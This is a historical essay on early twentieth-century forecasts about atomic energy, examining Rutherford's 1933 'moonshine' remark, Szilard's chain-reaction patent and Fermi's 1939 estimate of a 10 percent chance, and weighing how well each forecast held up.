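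H. C. Dickinson called atomic energy "possible, but unattainable practically" in a US government report on energy resources dated January 1939, the same month in which Hahn and Strassmann published their evidence of fission. He did not doubt that atoms held enormous energy, and calculated that turning a pound of hydrogen into helium would run a 1,000-horsepower motor for fifteen years. He wrote that if anyone released such energy without a means of control, observers in other solar systems would probably record a new star. Like Einstein, he objected that particle accelerators waste too much energy.

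Not all physicists agreed with these men. Aston was still confident in 1936, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, accepting a Nobel Prize in 1935, expected researchers to achieve explosive chain reactions. Press coverage also varied. Science News published *Vast Power from Atoms Hopeless for Industrial Uses* in 1936 and *May Yet Tap Atom's Energy, Yale Scientist Declares* in 1937.

### What each denial ruled out

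| Denial | Claim | Time limit | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Millikan, 1928, on breaking up atoms | Nature holds no large supply | A billion years | Refuted by the first reactor after 14 years |
| Millikan, 1928, on fusion | It cannot happen on earth | A billion years | Refuted by the hydrogen bomb after 24 years |
| Einstein, 1934 | No practical use, because bombardment wastes energy | None | Right about bombardment, wrong about practical use |
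| Eddington, 1935 | Not worth expecting | None | Reactor after about 7 years |
| Bohr, 1936 | Not worth expecting, and increasingly remote | None | Reactor after almost 7 years |
| Dickinson, 1938 | No practical use, because accelerators waste energy | None | Right about accelerators, wrong about practical use |

Only Millikan said that nature made it impossible to use atomic energy, and a single working reactor is enough to refute that. He was also the only one to give a time frame, which makes his error easy to measure.

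Einstein and Dickinson's objection has held up. Nobody has built a power station that fires a beam of particles at ordinary matter, and the Chicago reactor did not need a beam. Their mistake was to conclude that nobody would make practical use of atomic energy because this method wastes energy, which follows only if no other method turns up. Lev Landau, a young Soviet theorist, avoided that mistake in 1934. The physicist Rudolf Peierls recalled decades later that Landau had said getting atomic energy with charged particles looked like science fiction, but that "one is all set" if somebody found a reaction in which neutrons released more neutrons.

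Eddington and Bohr expressed low expectations of atomic energy, which a single event cannot refute. But their forecasts did badly when judged over their own lifetimes, since both men were alive when the first reactor ran.

### Why more knowledge made Bohr more doubtful

Bohr understood nuclear reactions better than almost anyone, but learning more about them had made him less hopeful. This was partly reasonable. Suppose a physicist in 1932 gives a 10 percent chance that someone will get useful energy from a known reaction, and another 10 percent that someone will get it from a reaction not yet discovered. If four years of measurements then show that the known reactions are hopeless, the physicist's total should fall from 20 percent to about 10, but not much further, because those measurements provide little evidence about undiscovered reactions.

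A thorough search that finds nothing is some evidence that there is nothing to find. By 1936 Fermi's group in Rome had worked through the periodic table, bombarding one element after another with neutrons, and had reported no reaction that could spread by itself. That would have been a good reason for further doubt if the group had understood all its results, but it had been splitting uranium since 1934 without knowing it. Between 1935 and 1938 chemists tried to identify as many as sixteen radioactive products of the uranium experiment, and attributed ten of them to new elements heavier than uranium.

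Bohr's own theory made the mistake harder to spot. Badash and colleagues cite the historian Roger Stuewer, who argues that Bohr thought of the nucleus as an elastic solid, which would fly into many pieces if hit hard enough. On that view, a slow neutron could not break up a uranium nucleus. Meitner and Frisch explained fission at Christmas 1938 by treating the nucleus as a drop of liquid, which a small disturbance can stretch until it divides in two.

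## Rutherford's "moonshine" remark of 1933

Ernest Rutherford made the most quoted forecast about atomic energy on 11 September 1933, when he opened a discussion of atomic transmutation at the British Association's annual meeting in Leicester. He had discovered the atomic nucleus and ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, and the press covered these meetings closely, so he could expect newspapers to repeat what he said. Most of his talk reviewed 25 years of research. His "moonshine" remark took up a few sentences, and reporters recorded its wording differently.

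### What the reporters wrote

Cartwright quotes The Times of 12 September, which reported Rutherford as saying that these processes might yield "very much more energy than the proton supplied", but that experimenters could not expect to gain energy from them "on the average". He called the method poor and inefficient, and said that anyone hoping to get power by transforming atoms "was talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, also quotes the next sentence, in which Rutherford said the subject was still interesting because it gave insight into atoms. The past tense in "was talking" suggests that the reporter was summarizing Rutherford rather than quoting him word for word.

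The New York Times printed a different sentence that day, which Badash and colleagues quote. In this version, Rutherford calls it moonshine to say that people can use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".

*Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the account in *Nature*, called hopes of power from transmutation "the merest moonshine". The sentence is unqualified, but it directly follows a passage about attacking nuclei with intense streams of particles at low voltages. In a fourth version, Rutherford calls the energy "a very poor kind of thing" and dismisses anyone who expects power from "these atoms". Today in Science History attributes this version to both *The Times* and the *New York Herald Tribune*. The *Herald Tribune* seems more likely, since the wording does not match the passage from *The Times*.

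The news also went round the world by cable. In Rutherford's native New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) ran under the heading "A theory exploded", and the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) under "Ideas prove moonshine". Both reported that experiments had disproved the hopes of releasing "the mighty energy of Nature", and that physicists had split the atom into at least eighty constituents. Whoever wrote the cable had probably misunderstood a remark, reported in *Nature*, about the eighty-odd chemical elements, so the rest of the summary deserves little trust.

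Rutherford was saying, if we include his qualification, that nobody in 1933 knew how to get useful energy out of atoms. That was true, and even Soddy would have accepted it. When the qualification is left out, he seemed to be saying that nobody ever would, which the Chicago reactor refuted nine years later.

Rutherford probably did qualify his remark, since a reporter in a hurry is more likely to leave out a qualification than to invent one. The Calgary Daily Herald of 7 October 1933, quoted in *Ernest Rutherford*, a collection of his sayings, has him adding a similar qualification, that the knowledge may some day be of practical value, "but there is no indication of it yet".

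Later retellings often omit Rutherford's reference to present knowledge. In *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* (1974), Anderson, who had helped to build the Chicago reactor, has Rutherford dismiss "the liberation of atomic energy on an industrial scale" without that qualification. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the lecture as an interview, but it is closer to the New York Times in treating the remark as one about the near future.

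### The energy balance

Rutherford was talking about experiments like Cockcroft and Walton's, which split lithium nuclei with protons. Each split releases about 17 million electron volts, or 170 times the energy of a proton accelerated to 100,000 electron volts.

That calculation leaves out the protons that miss. Rutherford estimated in 1936 that only about one in a hundred million succeeds. The machine has to accelerate all hundred million to 100,000 electron volts each, so one success takes 10 trillion electron volts and releases 17 million. The Times reported this distinction between what a single proton might yield and what an experimenter could expect "on the average".

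| Energy given to each proton (electron volts) | Energy spent per success (electron volts) | Energy in divided by energy out | Success rate needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 2 trillion | 120,000 | 1 in 850 |
| 100,000 | 10 trillion | 590,000 | 1 in 170 |
| 700,000 | 70 trillion | 4.1 million | 1 in 24 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 trillion | 5.9 million | 1 in 17 |

Rutherford mentioned the lowest and highest of these energies in 1936, and Cockcroft and Walton described a 700,000-volt apparatus at the Leicester meeting. The table simplifies by using the same success rate throughout. Faster protons succeed far more often, but the gap between energy used and energy released is too wide for this to matter. Atomic Archive gives the rate of direct hits by high-speed particles as one in a million. Even if every such hit split a nucleus, a machine using million-volt protons would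 use 59,000 times as much energy as the reactions released.

A better accelerator would not have solved the problem. A proton travelling through solid lithium passes far more electrons than nuclei and loses its energy to them a little at a time, so it usually stops before it hits a nucleus. A stronger beam sends in more protons, but each has the same small chance of hitting a nucleus. A higher voltage improves that chance, but accelerating each proton then takes more energy.

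The protons that miss still give their energy to the target as heat. At 100,000 volts, the nuclear reactions increase the apparatus's heat output by 0.00017 percent. Converting that heat back into electricity to run the machine would lose far more energy than the reactions add.

Rutherford showed the public how small the output was in March 1934, when he split atoms in front of an audience at the Royal Institution in London. *Famous Scientist*, a New Zealand newspaper report, gives the voltage as 100,000 and the rate as 1,000 atoms a minute. If each atom released 17 million electron volts, the apparatus would have taken about 700 years to release enough energy to lift an apple one metre.

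### The scientists the Associated Press asked

Other physicists had raised expectations earlier in 1933. In January Arno Brasch of the University of Berlin said he doubted that accelerators would be useful soon, but he was optimistic about experiments on a Swiss mountain, where he and a colleague had used lightning to drive their projectiles. A day later Karl Compton inspired the headline "Science Now Ready to Harness Vast Force". Compton was president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which was building a ten-million-volt generator.

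The New York Herald Tribune ran the Associated Press story about Rutherford's talk under the headline "Atom-Powered World Absurd, Scientists Told". Rabi and La Mer of Columbia University and Lind of the University of Minnesota agreed with Rutherford, but they accepted the same technical argument he did, so their agreement adds little support for his view.

Ernest Lawrence, who invented the cyclotron, a spiral particle accelerator, was unsure whether atomic energy could be harnessed but thought success was "purely a matter of marksmanship". With million-volt protons, he would have had to raise the success rate from one in a hundred million to one in 17, a roughly six-million-fold increase. Nobody can aim a proton at a particular nucleus, and even with perfect aim, electrons would have stopped most of the protons.

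Sheldon gave the best answer. He was right to expect discoveries that would get around Rutherford's arithmetic, although fission did not require the "new and fundamental principles" he expected. Physicists could explain it within weeks using the electrical repulsion between protons, the forces that hold a nucleus together and Einstein's equation, all known in 1933. But Sheldon's argument would support almost any hope and gave no reason to expect success in ten years rather than a hundred.

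### Rutherford's other statements

By 1933, Rutherford had been talking about atomic energy for thirty years. In 1903 he joked to a colleague that, with a proper detonator, someone might start a wave of atomic disintegration that turned the whole earth into helium. The colleague published the remark, and the idea that "some fool in a laboratory" might blow up the universe became associated with Rutherford. In his 1904 textbook *Radio-Activity*, he wrote, this time seriously, that people could get an enormous amount of energy from a small quantity of matter if they ever learned to control the rate at which radioactive elements decay.

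By 1914 Rutherford was more doubtful. In lectures to the US National Academy of Sciences that April, he said that every attempt to change the rate of decay had failed and that the atomic bombs in Wells's new novel did "not at present seem at all promising". In February 1916 he told a public meeting that scientists were interested in releasing atomic energy, but that he hoped they would not succeed until people had learned to live in peace.

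In January 1922 Rutherford gave his friend Arthur Smithells, a chemist, a different reason for doubt. He wrote that Smithells need not worry about atomic disintegration because anything feasible of that kind "should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". This is a reasonable argument against a reaction that could spread through ordinary rock or seawater, but a weak one against a reaction that needs an unusual arrangement of rare materials, which nature might produce only once or twice in billions of years. In 1972 French scientists found that such a chain reaction had in fact occurred in uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon about two billion years ago, when natural uranium contained more uranium-235.

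Around 1930, at a Royal Society social event, Rutherford told Maurice Hankey, secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that experiments on nuclear transformation might some day matter to the country's defence. Badash and colleagues take the story from a 1961 book by Ronald Clark, who had checked it with Hankey. They find it hard to tell whether Rutherford was making idle conversation or expressing a real intuition, as Hankey believed.

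In a January 1936 lecture marking the bicentenary of James Watt's birth, Rutherford repeated his case against accelerators, but said that neutrons, which work well even at very low speeds, opened up "new possibilities, if only a method could be found" of producing them in quantity with little energy. This described the problem much better than the reports from 1933 had. But he still treated neutrons as something an experimenter would have to keep supplying, and did not mention that a reaction might produce its own, as Landau had pointed out two years earlier. Rutherford died in October 1937, fourteen months before the discovery of fission.

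### Whether he meant it

The historian of science John G. Jenkin suggested in 2011 that Rutherford's public denials were insincere. According to Backreaction, Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and adopted "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a devastating new weapon.

There is some evidence for this. The conversation with Hankey shows that Rutherford had thought about military uses, and the 1916 lecture shows that he worried about them. He also had neutrons in mind at Leicester, since Nature's account of the meeting calls the neutron "a very powerful weapon of research". His argument about protons did not apply to neutrons, and no reported version of the moonshine remark mentions that.

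The evidence against the idea that Rutherford was hiding the neutron route is stronger than the evidence for it. He would hardly have described the route in a public lecture that Nature then printed if he wanted to hide it. He had also been sceptical since 1914, long before anyone knew of a workable route, and he was just as dismissive in his private letter to Smithells. His conversation with Hankey took place about two years before Chadwick discovered the neutron, so it cannot be evidence that he had seen how neutrons might be used.

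A simpler explanation is that Rutherford thought useful atomic energy was unlikely but would matter a great deal in a war. Someone who gives a weapon a 5 percent chance might dismiss it in front of reporters and still mention it to a defence official. Rutherford also had an ordinary motive for putting it strongly, since exaggerated newspaper stories irritated him. In November 1936 he complained of "loose and uninformed talk" about the dangers of science.

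If Jenkin is right that Rutherford did not believe the remark, it is not evidence of how well he could forecast. The philosopher Toby Ord, who uses the remark as an example of expert error, replies that the public would still have been wrong to trust a confident statement by a leading authority. *Failures in technology forecasting*, a response to Ord, objects that this lesson may apply only where experts have a reason to hide what they think.

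### Scoring the remark

| What Rutherford might have meant | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Beams of protons will not supply useful power | Right, and still right 93 years later |
| Nobody can get useful power with the means and knowledge of 1933 | Right, but says nothing about later discoveries |
| Nobody will ever get useful power from atoms | Wrong; first reactor after 9 years, first usable electricity after 18 |

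Only the third version is a failed forecast, and it would score as badly as any other flat denial. But the first version fits the report in The Times and the second fits the one in the New York Times, so scoring Rutherford on the third alone would be unfair.

None of the reported wordings of Rutherford's remark includes a time frame, though he may have been thinking of the next few decades. If so, the qualification about present knowledge would not make him right, and his forecast would be correct only as a claim about proton beams. He did not estimate the chance that some other method would work, which a government or an investor would have needed to know.

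Many people took the remark as a denial that atomic energy would ever be useful. The Calgary Daily Herald ran the headline "Power Flow From Atoms Impossible" above an article in which Rutherford acknowledged that the research might have practical value some day. Leo Szilard, who read about the speech in London, took it the same way and started looking for a method that would prove Rutherford wrong.

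## Szilard's chain reaction, 1933 to 1938

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, was 35 and had never worked in nuclear physics when he read about Rutherford's speech. He had left Berlin that spring, after Hitler took power, and was helping other refugee scholars find posts in Britain. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled that he thought of a way round Rutherford's argument while crossing a London street. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. The reaction would supply its own neutrons, so nobody would have to keep firing a beam at it. Szilard did not know whether such an element existed or how to look for one.

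### When he had the idea

The story of the street crossing comes from Szilard himself, who gave differing accounts of it decades later. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data, quotes the best-known version, from Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, which sets the crossing by Russell Square on 12 September 1933, the day The Times reported the speech. Jardine, in *A Point of View*, points out that Szilard told the story twice. In one version he had the idea as soon as he read the report, and in the other he thought about the problem for weeks and solved it in early October. She prefers October, partly because Szilard said a heavy cold had kept him away from Rutherford's lecture, but calls this surmise. UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb* puts the crossing at High Holborn, further down the same road, but says the exact spot is unknown.

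Szilard's earlier idea for a chain reaction was worse. According to Badash and colleagues, he visited Rutherford in Cambridge and proposed a reaction in two stages. Alpha particles would knock protons out of light elements, and each proton would split a lithium nucleus into two more alpha particles. In theory, the number of alpha particles would double in each cycle. But both kinds of particle are charged, so Rutherford's objection applied to each stage. If one particle in a million caused a reaction at each stage, a trillion alpha particles would produce a million protons, which would split one lithium nucleus and release two alpha particles.

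Rutherford was so annoyed that he complained to the first person he met in the corridor, and Szilard told his friend Edward Teller that he had been "thrown out of Rutherford's office". Badash and colleagues suggest that this reception may have led Szilard to think about neutrons instead of charged particles. If so, 12 September is too early a date for the neutron idea, because he would hardly have had time to visit Cambridge between reading the newspaper and crossing the road.

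The first firm date is 12 March 1934, when Szilard began filing patent applications. Five days later Szilard (1934) wrote to Sir Hugo Hirst, head of Britain's General Electric Company, and enclosed some pages of Wells's novel. He joked that it was all moonshine, but said that the writers' forecast might prove more accurate than the scientists'. Physicists had "conclusive arguments" why nobody could create new sources of energy at present, he wrote, but he was not sure "whether they do not miss the point". He accepted Rutherford's argument about existing methods but doubted that it settled the question. The letter is the nearest thing to a forecast that Szilard wrote down at the time, though he gave neither a date nor odds.

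### What the patent proposed

One of Szilard's applications became British patent 630,726, on nuclear chain reactions. It describes a reactor in some detail, including pumps, a heat exchanger and a turbine, but the reactions inside it would not have worked. Wellerstein goes through the main reactions, which use beryllium and carbon.

| Reaction | Energy released (million electron volts) | Problem |
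| --- | --- | --- |
| Beryllium-9 + neutron → beryllium-8 + double neutron | −1.7 | Needs a particle that does not hold together |
| Carbon-12 + double neutron → carbon-13 + neutron | 4.9 | Needs the same particle |
| Beryllium-9 + neutron → beryllium-8 + two neutrons | −1.7 | Uses up energy |
| For comparison: uranium-235 + neutron → two large fragments + 2.5 neutrons on average | About 200 | Unknown until December 1938 |

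The first two reactions form a loop. An ordinary neutron picks up a second neutron from beryllium and becomes a double neutron, which then loses the extra one to carbon. Carbon holds an added neutron more tightly than beryllium does, so each round releases about 3.3 million electron volts. The loop depends on the double neutron. Szilard wrote in 1935 that he had reason to believe in "heavier isotopes of the neutron", and his examples included a group of four. But two neutrons do not stay together, and physicists did not report even a short-lived pair until 2012. The loop also returns only one neutron for each one it uses, so every neutron that escaped would have ended a chain.

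The third reaction needs only ordinary neutrons and doubles their number, as fission can. But a beryllium-8 nucleus and a free neutron together weigh more than a beryllium-9 nucleus, and the incoming neutron has to supply the difference from its kinetic energy. The two neutrons that come out therefore share less energy than the incoming one had, and after a few steps the neutrons are too slow to free any more. Each beryllium-8 nucleus also splits into two helium nuclei, but this releases less than 0.1 million electron volts.

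Szilard thought this reaction would release energy because he relied on a published mass for helium that was wrong. The reaction actually absorbs energy, but an error of about 0.02 percent in the mass is enough to make it appear to release energy. He wondered why beryllium did not fall apart by itself, and guessed that a neutron had to "tickle" it first. The physicist Hans Bethe later found the error.

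Szilard did better on how much material a chain reaction needs. In a draft of his application, *Transmutation of chemical elements*, he treated the neutrons as diffusing through the material and calculated a critical thickness. This thickness depends on the average distance *a* that a neutron travels between collisions and the average number of collisions *f* needed to produce one new neutron. The draft deals with a hollow shell, but for a solid ball the same equation gives a critical radius of about 1.8 × *a* × √*f*. If *a* is 5 centimetres and *f* is 9, the ball needs a radius of about 27 centimetres. Szilard noted that a surrounding layer of water or lead would reduce the critical size by scattering neutrons back in, and that a shell thicker than the critical thickness could explode. The same analysis applies to uranium, but in 1934 nobody could estimate *f* for any element.

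Szilard's patent application of March 1934 also had a passage, missing from the final patent, about chains that use ordinary neutrons alone. He wrote that these are possible only in a "metastable" element, one heavy enough to release energy by breaking into parts, and gave uranium and thorium as examples. He was right about uranium, but his evidence was that both elements emit alpha particles, which many elements do without being able to sustain a chain reaction. He also did not describe a nucleus breaking into two large pieces. Hargittai writes in *Leo Szilard* that Szilard imagined at the traffic lights that a nucleus would "split into smaller parts", but that makes the idea sound closer to fission than the patent does.

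Szilard had read Wells and wanted to keep the patent secret in case someone used it to make bombs. British law allowed secrecy only if he assigned the patent to the government. He explained his ideas to army researchers at Woolwich in September 1935, and Coombes (1935), the Director of Artillery, replied that the War Office saw no reason for secrecy. The Admiralty accepted the patent and sealed it in 1936.

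### Was it reasonable to dismiss him?

In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein argues that people see Szilard's patent as prophetic only because they now know which parts to ignore. Szilard's scheme lacked its essential component, a reaction that releases more neutrons than it absorbs, and relied instead on several wrong assumptions. Wellerstein calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary" and says that no experiment supported any of his speculations.

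A commenter on the blog called "Gene" disagrees. He points out that the physicists who dismissed Szilard had not read the patent, and thinks they simply believed atomic energy was impossible. The beryllium reaction did release energy according to the masses published at the time, and Rutherford had suggested heavier neutrons in 1920. Gene also thinks some of what looks like confusion is good patent drafting, since an inventor tries to cover every variation. Above all, Szilard named beryllium, bromine and uranium as likely elements, and uranium was right. Wellerstein replies that uranium was a lucky guess and that Gene is picking the correct parts out of a "swamp of wrongness".

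Gene convincingly explains why physicists ignored Szilard, but this does not show that they were wrong to doubt his patent. The patent's main reactions could not work, so an expert who gave them a low probability judged well.

Szilard proposed to test all 92 elements, one after another, for extra neutrons. This search did not depend on his theory, because it would have detected the neutrons whatever process released them. He asked for £2,000 for equipment and an assistant. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with such "fantastic ideas" in England, though he might in Russia. The chemist Chaim Weizmann, later the first president of Israel, tried to raise the money and failed.

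Szilard's proposed test was also feasible. In the summer of 1934 he and T. A. Chalmers, working with a London hospital's radium, found that its gamma rays knock slow neutrons out of beryllium. An experimenter could distinguish these neutrons from the fast ones released in fission. When Szilard used such a source on uranium in March 1939, he and a colleague saw the extra neutrons in one afternoon. Wellerstein doubts that he would have succeeded earlier, since he was a better theorist than experimenter and did not plan to start with uranium. Even so, £2,000 was not much to spend on testing an idea that nobody had shown to be impossible.

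### Others who saw what was missing

At least three other physicists thought about chain reactions before the discovery of fission, but the evidence for what they thought varies. In 1934, Lev Landau described the requirement, neutrons that release more neutrons, as clearly as Szilard did and without Szilard's mistakes, but the only source for his remark is Peierls's recollection.

Badash and colleagues report that Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in his 1935 Nobel speech, reasoned that scientists who could build up and break down elements at will would also learn to cause "veritable chemical chain reactions". He was more confident than Landau but less specific, and the passage does not mention neutrons.

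John Dunning, a physicist at Columbia University, wrote in his laboratory notebook on 26 January 1939 that he had considered a self-perpetuating neutron reaction "since 1932-35 as a main hope" of releasing atomic energy. He wrote this the day after his group confirmed fission, so he might have exaggerated his foresight, though he had little reason to in a private notebook.

If all three accounts are right, the idea that a chain reaction needed extra neutrons was not rare among nuclear physicists by 1935. They did not yet know of an element that released them, although Fermi's group in Rome had been bombarding one, uranium, since 1934.

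### Why nobody recognized fission

Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, explains how Fermi went wrong. When a heavy nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually turns into the next element up. Fermi therefore expected uranium, element 92, to become element 93, and perhaps 94. He found at least four different rates of decay, more than he expected. He showed chemically that the one with a half-life of 13 minutes did not come from any element between 86 and 92. He assumed that a neutron could knock nothing bigger than an alpha particle out of a nucleus, so he saw no need to check lighter elements and concluded that he had made something heavier than uranium.

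The German chemist Ida Noddack objected almost at once, writing in 1934 that Fermi had not ruled out that uranium was breaking into several large pieces. His group discussed her paper but never tested the idea. Emilio Segrè, a member of the group, later suggested that they distrusted her because she and her husband had wrongly claimed to have discovered element 43. That element, now called technetium, turned out to be the source of Fermi's 13-minute activity. Noddack had also published in a journal few physicists read. Pearson is sure that Szilard would have followed up her idea if he had heard of it.

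Theory as well as experience supported the belief that nuclei lose only small pieces. George Gamow's 1928 explanation of how alpha particles escape from a nucleus implies that larger fragments are far less likely to escape. For uranium hit by a slow neutron, the theory gives a probability of splitting in half that is 10⁴⁵³ times lower than that of releasing an alpha particle. The calculation assumes that the neutron knocks out a ready-made piece while the rest of the nucleus stays as it was. In fission the whole nucleus changes shape, so the calculation does not apply.

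Physicists could have asked what would happen if uranium split. Aston's atomic weights already implied a large release of energy, and Werner Heisenberg's rough theory of the nucleus, worked out by 1933, implied that the split would also release neutrons. Uranium-238 has 1.59 neutrons for every proton, while the most common form of barium, one possible fragment, has 1.46, so the fragments start with more neutrons than they can hold. Nobody seems to have put these facts together until after fission was discovered.

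Several groups nearly discovered fission by accident. Fermi put uranium in a detector in which fission would have produced huge electrical pulses, but he wrapped the uranium in aluminium foil to block its natural alpha particles, and the foil also stopped the fission fragments. Other groups apparently saw the pulses and blamed faulty electronics. In Berlin in 1936, Strassmann thought he had found barium, and Meitner told him to throw the results away. In Paris in 1938, Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavel Savić found a substance that behaved like lanthanum, element 57. It was lanthanum, but they at first took it for actinium, a chemically similar element much closer to uranium in the periodic table.

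Segrè and his colleague Edoardo Amaldi thought someone could have discovered fission as early as 1935. If they were right, a sheet of foil and a few misjudgements delayed the discovery by more than three years. No forecaster in 1934 could have foreseen those accidents, so even one who understood the physics perfectly would have had to give a range of several years for the discovery.

### The withdrawal

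In 1938 Szilard, by then in the United States, was still looking for an element that could sustain a chain reaction. His last candidate was indium, which seemed to have more radioactive forms than it should. After two weeks of experiments in Rochester, New York, he found an explanation that did not involve neutrons splitting indium. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty asking to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. Hahn and Strassmann submitted their paper on barium the next day.

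Szilard heard about fission in January from the physicist Eugene Wigner. He saw at once that the fragments ought to release neutrons, and on 26 January he cabled London to cancel his letter. Five years of searching for the reaction without success had prepared him to recognize it.

By his own account, Szilard had given up on all chain reactions in December, not just on indium. His experiments did not justify that. Suppose a physicist gives a 20 percent chance that some element will sustain a chain reaction, and spreads that chance evenly over all 92. Ruling out beryllium and indium lowers the total only to 19.7 percent. If nine-tenths of the original chance rested on those two elements, ruling them out lowers the total to 2.4 percent. Szilard had named uranium in 1934, so he had reason to be closer to 19.7 percent. But he never tested uranium, probably because, as Gene suggests, he trusted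 the good physicists who said they were making new elements from it.

When an optimist gives up, a forecaster needs to know which possibilities the optimist has tested. Szilard had thought about neutron chain reactions longer and harder than anyone. His discouragement in December 1938 was good evidence that beryllium and indium would not sustain one, but it was almost no evidence about uranium, which Hahn and Strassmann had already split.

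## Fermi's 10 percent and the other forecasts of 1939

News of fission reached American physicists in January 1939, and within about two weeks Enrico Fermi had given a numerical estimate of the chance of a chain reaction. Fermi had just moved from Rome to Columbia University in New York. Szilard recalled being convinced that the fragments of a split uranium nucleus must give off neutrons, and wanting physicists to keep any such result from the Germans. He asked I. I. Rabi, one of Fermi's colleagues at Columbia, to pass this on to Fermi.

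A few days later Rabi reported that Fermi had said "Nuts!" Rabi didn't know why, so he and Szilard went to Fermi's office to ask. Fermi answered that there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons, "and then of course that a chain reaction can be made". Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10 percent. Rabi replied that this was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". He said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a 10 percent chance of dying, he would get excited.

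### What had a 10 percent chance

Fermi's sentence covers two steps, the release of neutrons and a chain reaction. The most natural reading is that he gave a 10 percent chance that both would happen. He did not mention a bomb or a date. Rabi raised the danger of death, presumably because Szilard's message had mentioned bombs, but a bomb would have required several more steps after a chain reaction.

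Later versions of the story simplify it. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* (If Anyone Builds It), an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of AI, leaves out the neutrons and applies the 10 percent to chain reactions in general. It also has Fermi reconsidering as soon as Rabi answers him, but in Szilard's account Fermi did not change his position that day.

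Badash and colleagues treat "Nuts!" as Fermi's reply to the proposal for secrecy, which went against his belief in open science. *If Anyone Builds It* treats it as a dismissal of the idea of a chain reaction and asks what physical argument Fermi could have had. The first reading seems more likely, because Fermi had himself talked about neutrons and a chain reaction at a conference in Washington a few days earlier. He did have at least one reason for doubt, since nobody had detected any neutrons from fission. A physicist interviewed by Web of Stories, who heard about the idea in Washington at the time, recalled that at the very end of January nobody knew whether the extra neutrons existed.

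Yudkowsky and Soares also reject some readers' defence of Fermi, that a chain reaction would already have blown up the earth if it were possible. There is no evidence that Fermi reasoned this way, but Otto Frisch did. When a colleague in Copenhagen suggested a chain reaction to him, Frisch concluded that fission must release too few neutrons to sustain one, since uranium deposits still existed. Rutherford had made much the same argument in 1922.

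The only source for the story is a taped interview Szilard gave in about 1960, some twenty years after the event and several years after Fermi's death. Szilard was describing an argument he had turned out to win, so he had some reason to sharpen the story. It is good evidence that Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely but worth discussing, and weaker evidence that his figure was 10 percent rather than 5 or 20.

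### How Fermi changed his mind

Experimenters found the neutrons about a month later. Szilard and Walter Zinn saw them at Columbia on 3 March. Fermi's experiment worked badly at first because his source gave off fast neutrons like those from fission. He then borrowed Szilard's source of slow neutrons and saw the fission neutrons too. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published the discovery first, on 18 March.

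How much this should have changed Fermi's estimate depends on which step he had doubted. Every row of this table starts from a 10 percent probability for the two steps together.

| Chance that fission releases neutrons | Chance of a chain reaction if it does | Forecast once the neutrons are found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| 20 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
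| 50 percent | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| 100 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |

Szilard's account fits the upper rows. That spring he, Fermi and Herbert Anderson tested uranium in water and found that the uranium released more neutrons than it absorbed. Szilard recalled that they believed for a while that this mixture would sustain a chain reaction. Fermi's recollection fits the lower rows better. He said in 1954 that physicists at the Washington conference had thought it fairly plausible that fission released some neutrons, which would mean he mostly doubted the second step. Both men were speaking many years later, and the evidence does not show which was right.

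The optimism about water faded after George Placzek, a physicist at Cornell, pointed out that water absorbs too many neutrons. Using less water would reduce that loss, but the neutrons would then slow down less efficiently and the uranium would capture more of them without splitting. Szilard turned to graphite, and in July he wrote to Fermi urging him to skip the detailed measurements and gather enough graphite and uranium to approach a critical mass. Fermi replied that he had considered carbon too, and that it would have to absorb extremely few neutrons. He had based his calculation on a uniform mixture of uranium and carbon, which both men knew to be worse than lumps of uranium spaced through the carbon. Szilard concluded that Fermi, who spent the summer in Michigan working on cosmic rays, was not taking the matter seriously.

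He had good reason to be unsure. A reactor would run only if the product of three quantities exceeded 1: the neutrons released for each one the uranium absorbed, the share of slow neutrons that reached the uranium and not the graphite, and the share that slowed down without being captured on the way. Even the best design would reach only about 1.1. Experimenters could measure each quantity to within about 20 percent, which gives an error of about 35 percent in the product. If the measured product was 1.1, the chance that the true figure exceeded 1 was about 60 percent, and if it was 0.9, the chance was nearly 40 percent. Fermi later joked that optimists tended to get high values and pessimists like himself low ones.

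Szilard thought that he and Fermi had disagreed from the first day about what it meant to be conservative. Fermi wanted to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and take precautions. Two people can disagree about what to do in this way even if they agree on the odds. They disagreed about secrecy, for example. In March, after the neutrons had been found, Fermi still wanted to publish. He agreed to wait only because Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him, and he changed his mind again when the Paris result came out.

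Yudkowsky has attributed a second forecast to Fermi, from about 1940, that net power from fission was fifty years away, if it was possible at all. He was writing from memory and had not kept the citation. Neither Szilard's recollections nor the survey by Badash and colleagues contains anything like it. Yudkowsky also cites Wilbur Wright's remark in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and in a passage quoted in *Failures in technology forecasting* he guesses that outsiders still felt atomic energy was "fifty years away" while the Chicago reactor was running. He may have mixed up these stories. Until someone finds a source, the remark should not count as one of Fermi's forecasts.

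### Other American physicists

Robert Oppenheimer, a theorist at Berkeley, changed his mind about fission within hours. When his colleague Luis Alvarez told him about a newspaper report of it, Oppenheimer "proved" that it was impossible, using the same kind of argument about escaping fragments that had misled physicists since 1928. Alvarez then showed him the large electrical pulses that the fragments made in a detector. Within minutes Oppenheimer suggested that fission should also release neutrons, and he was soon talking about power and bombs.

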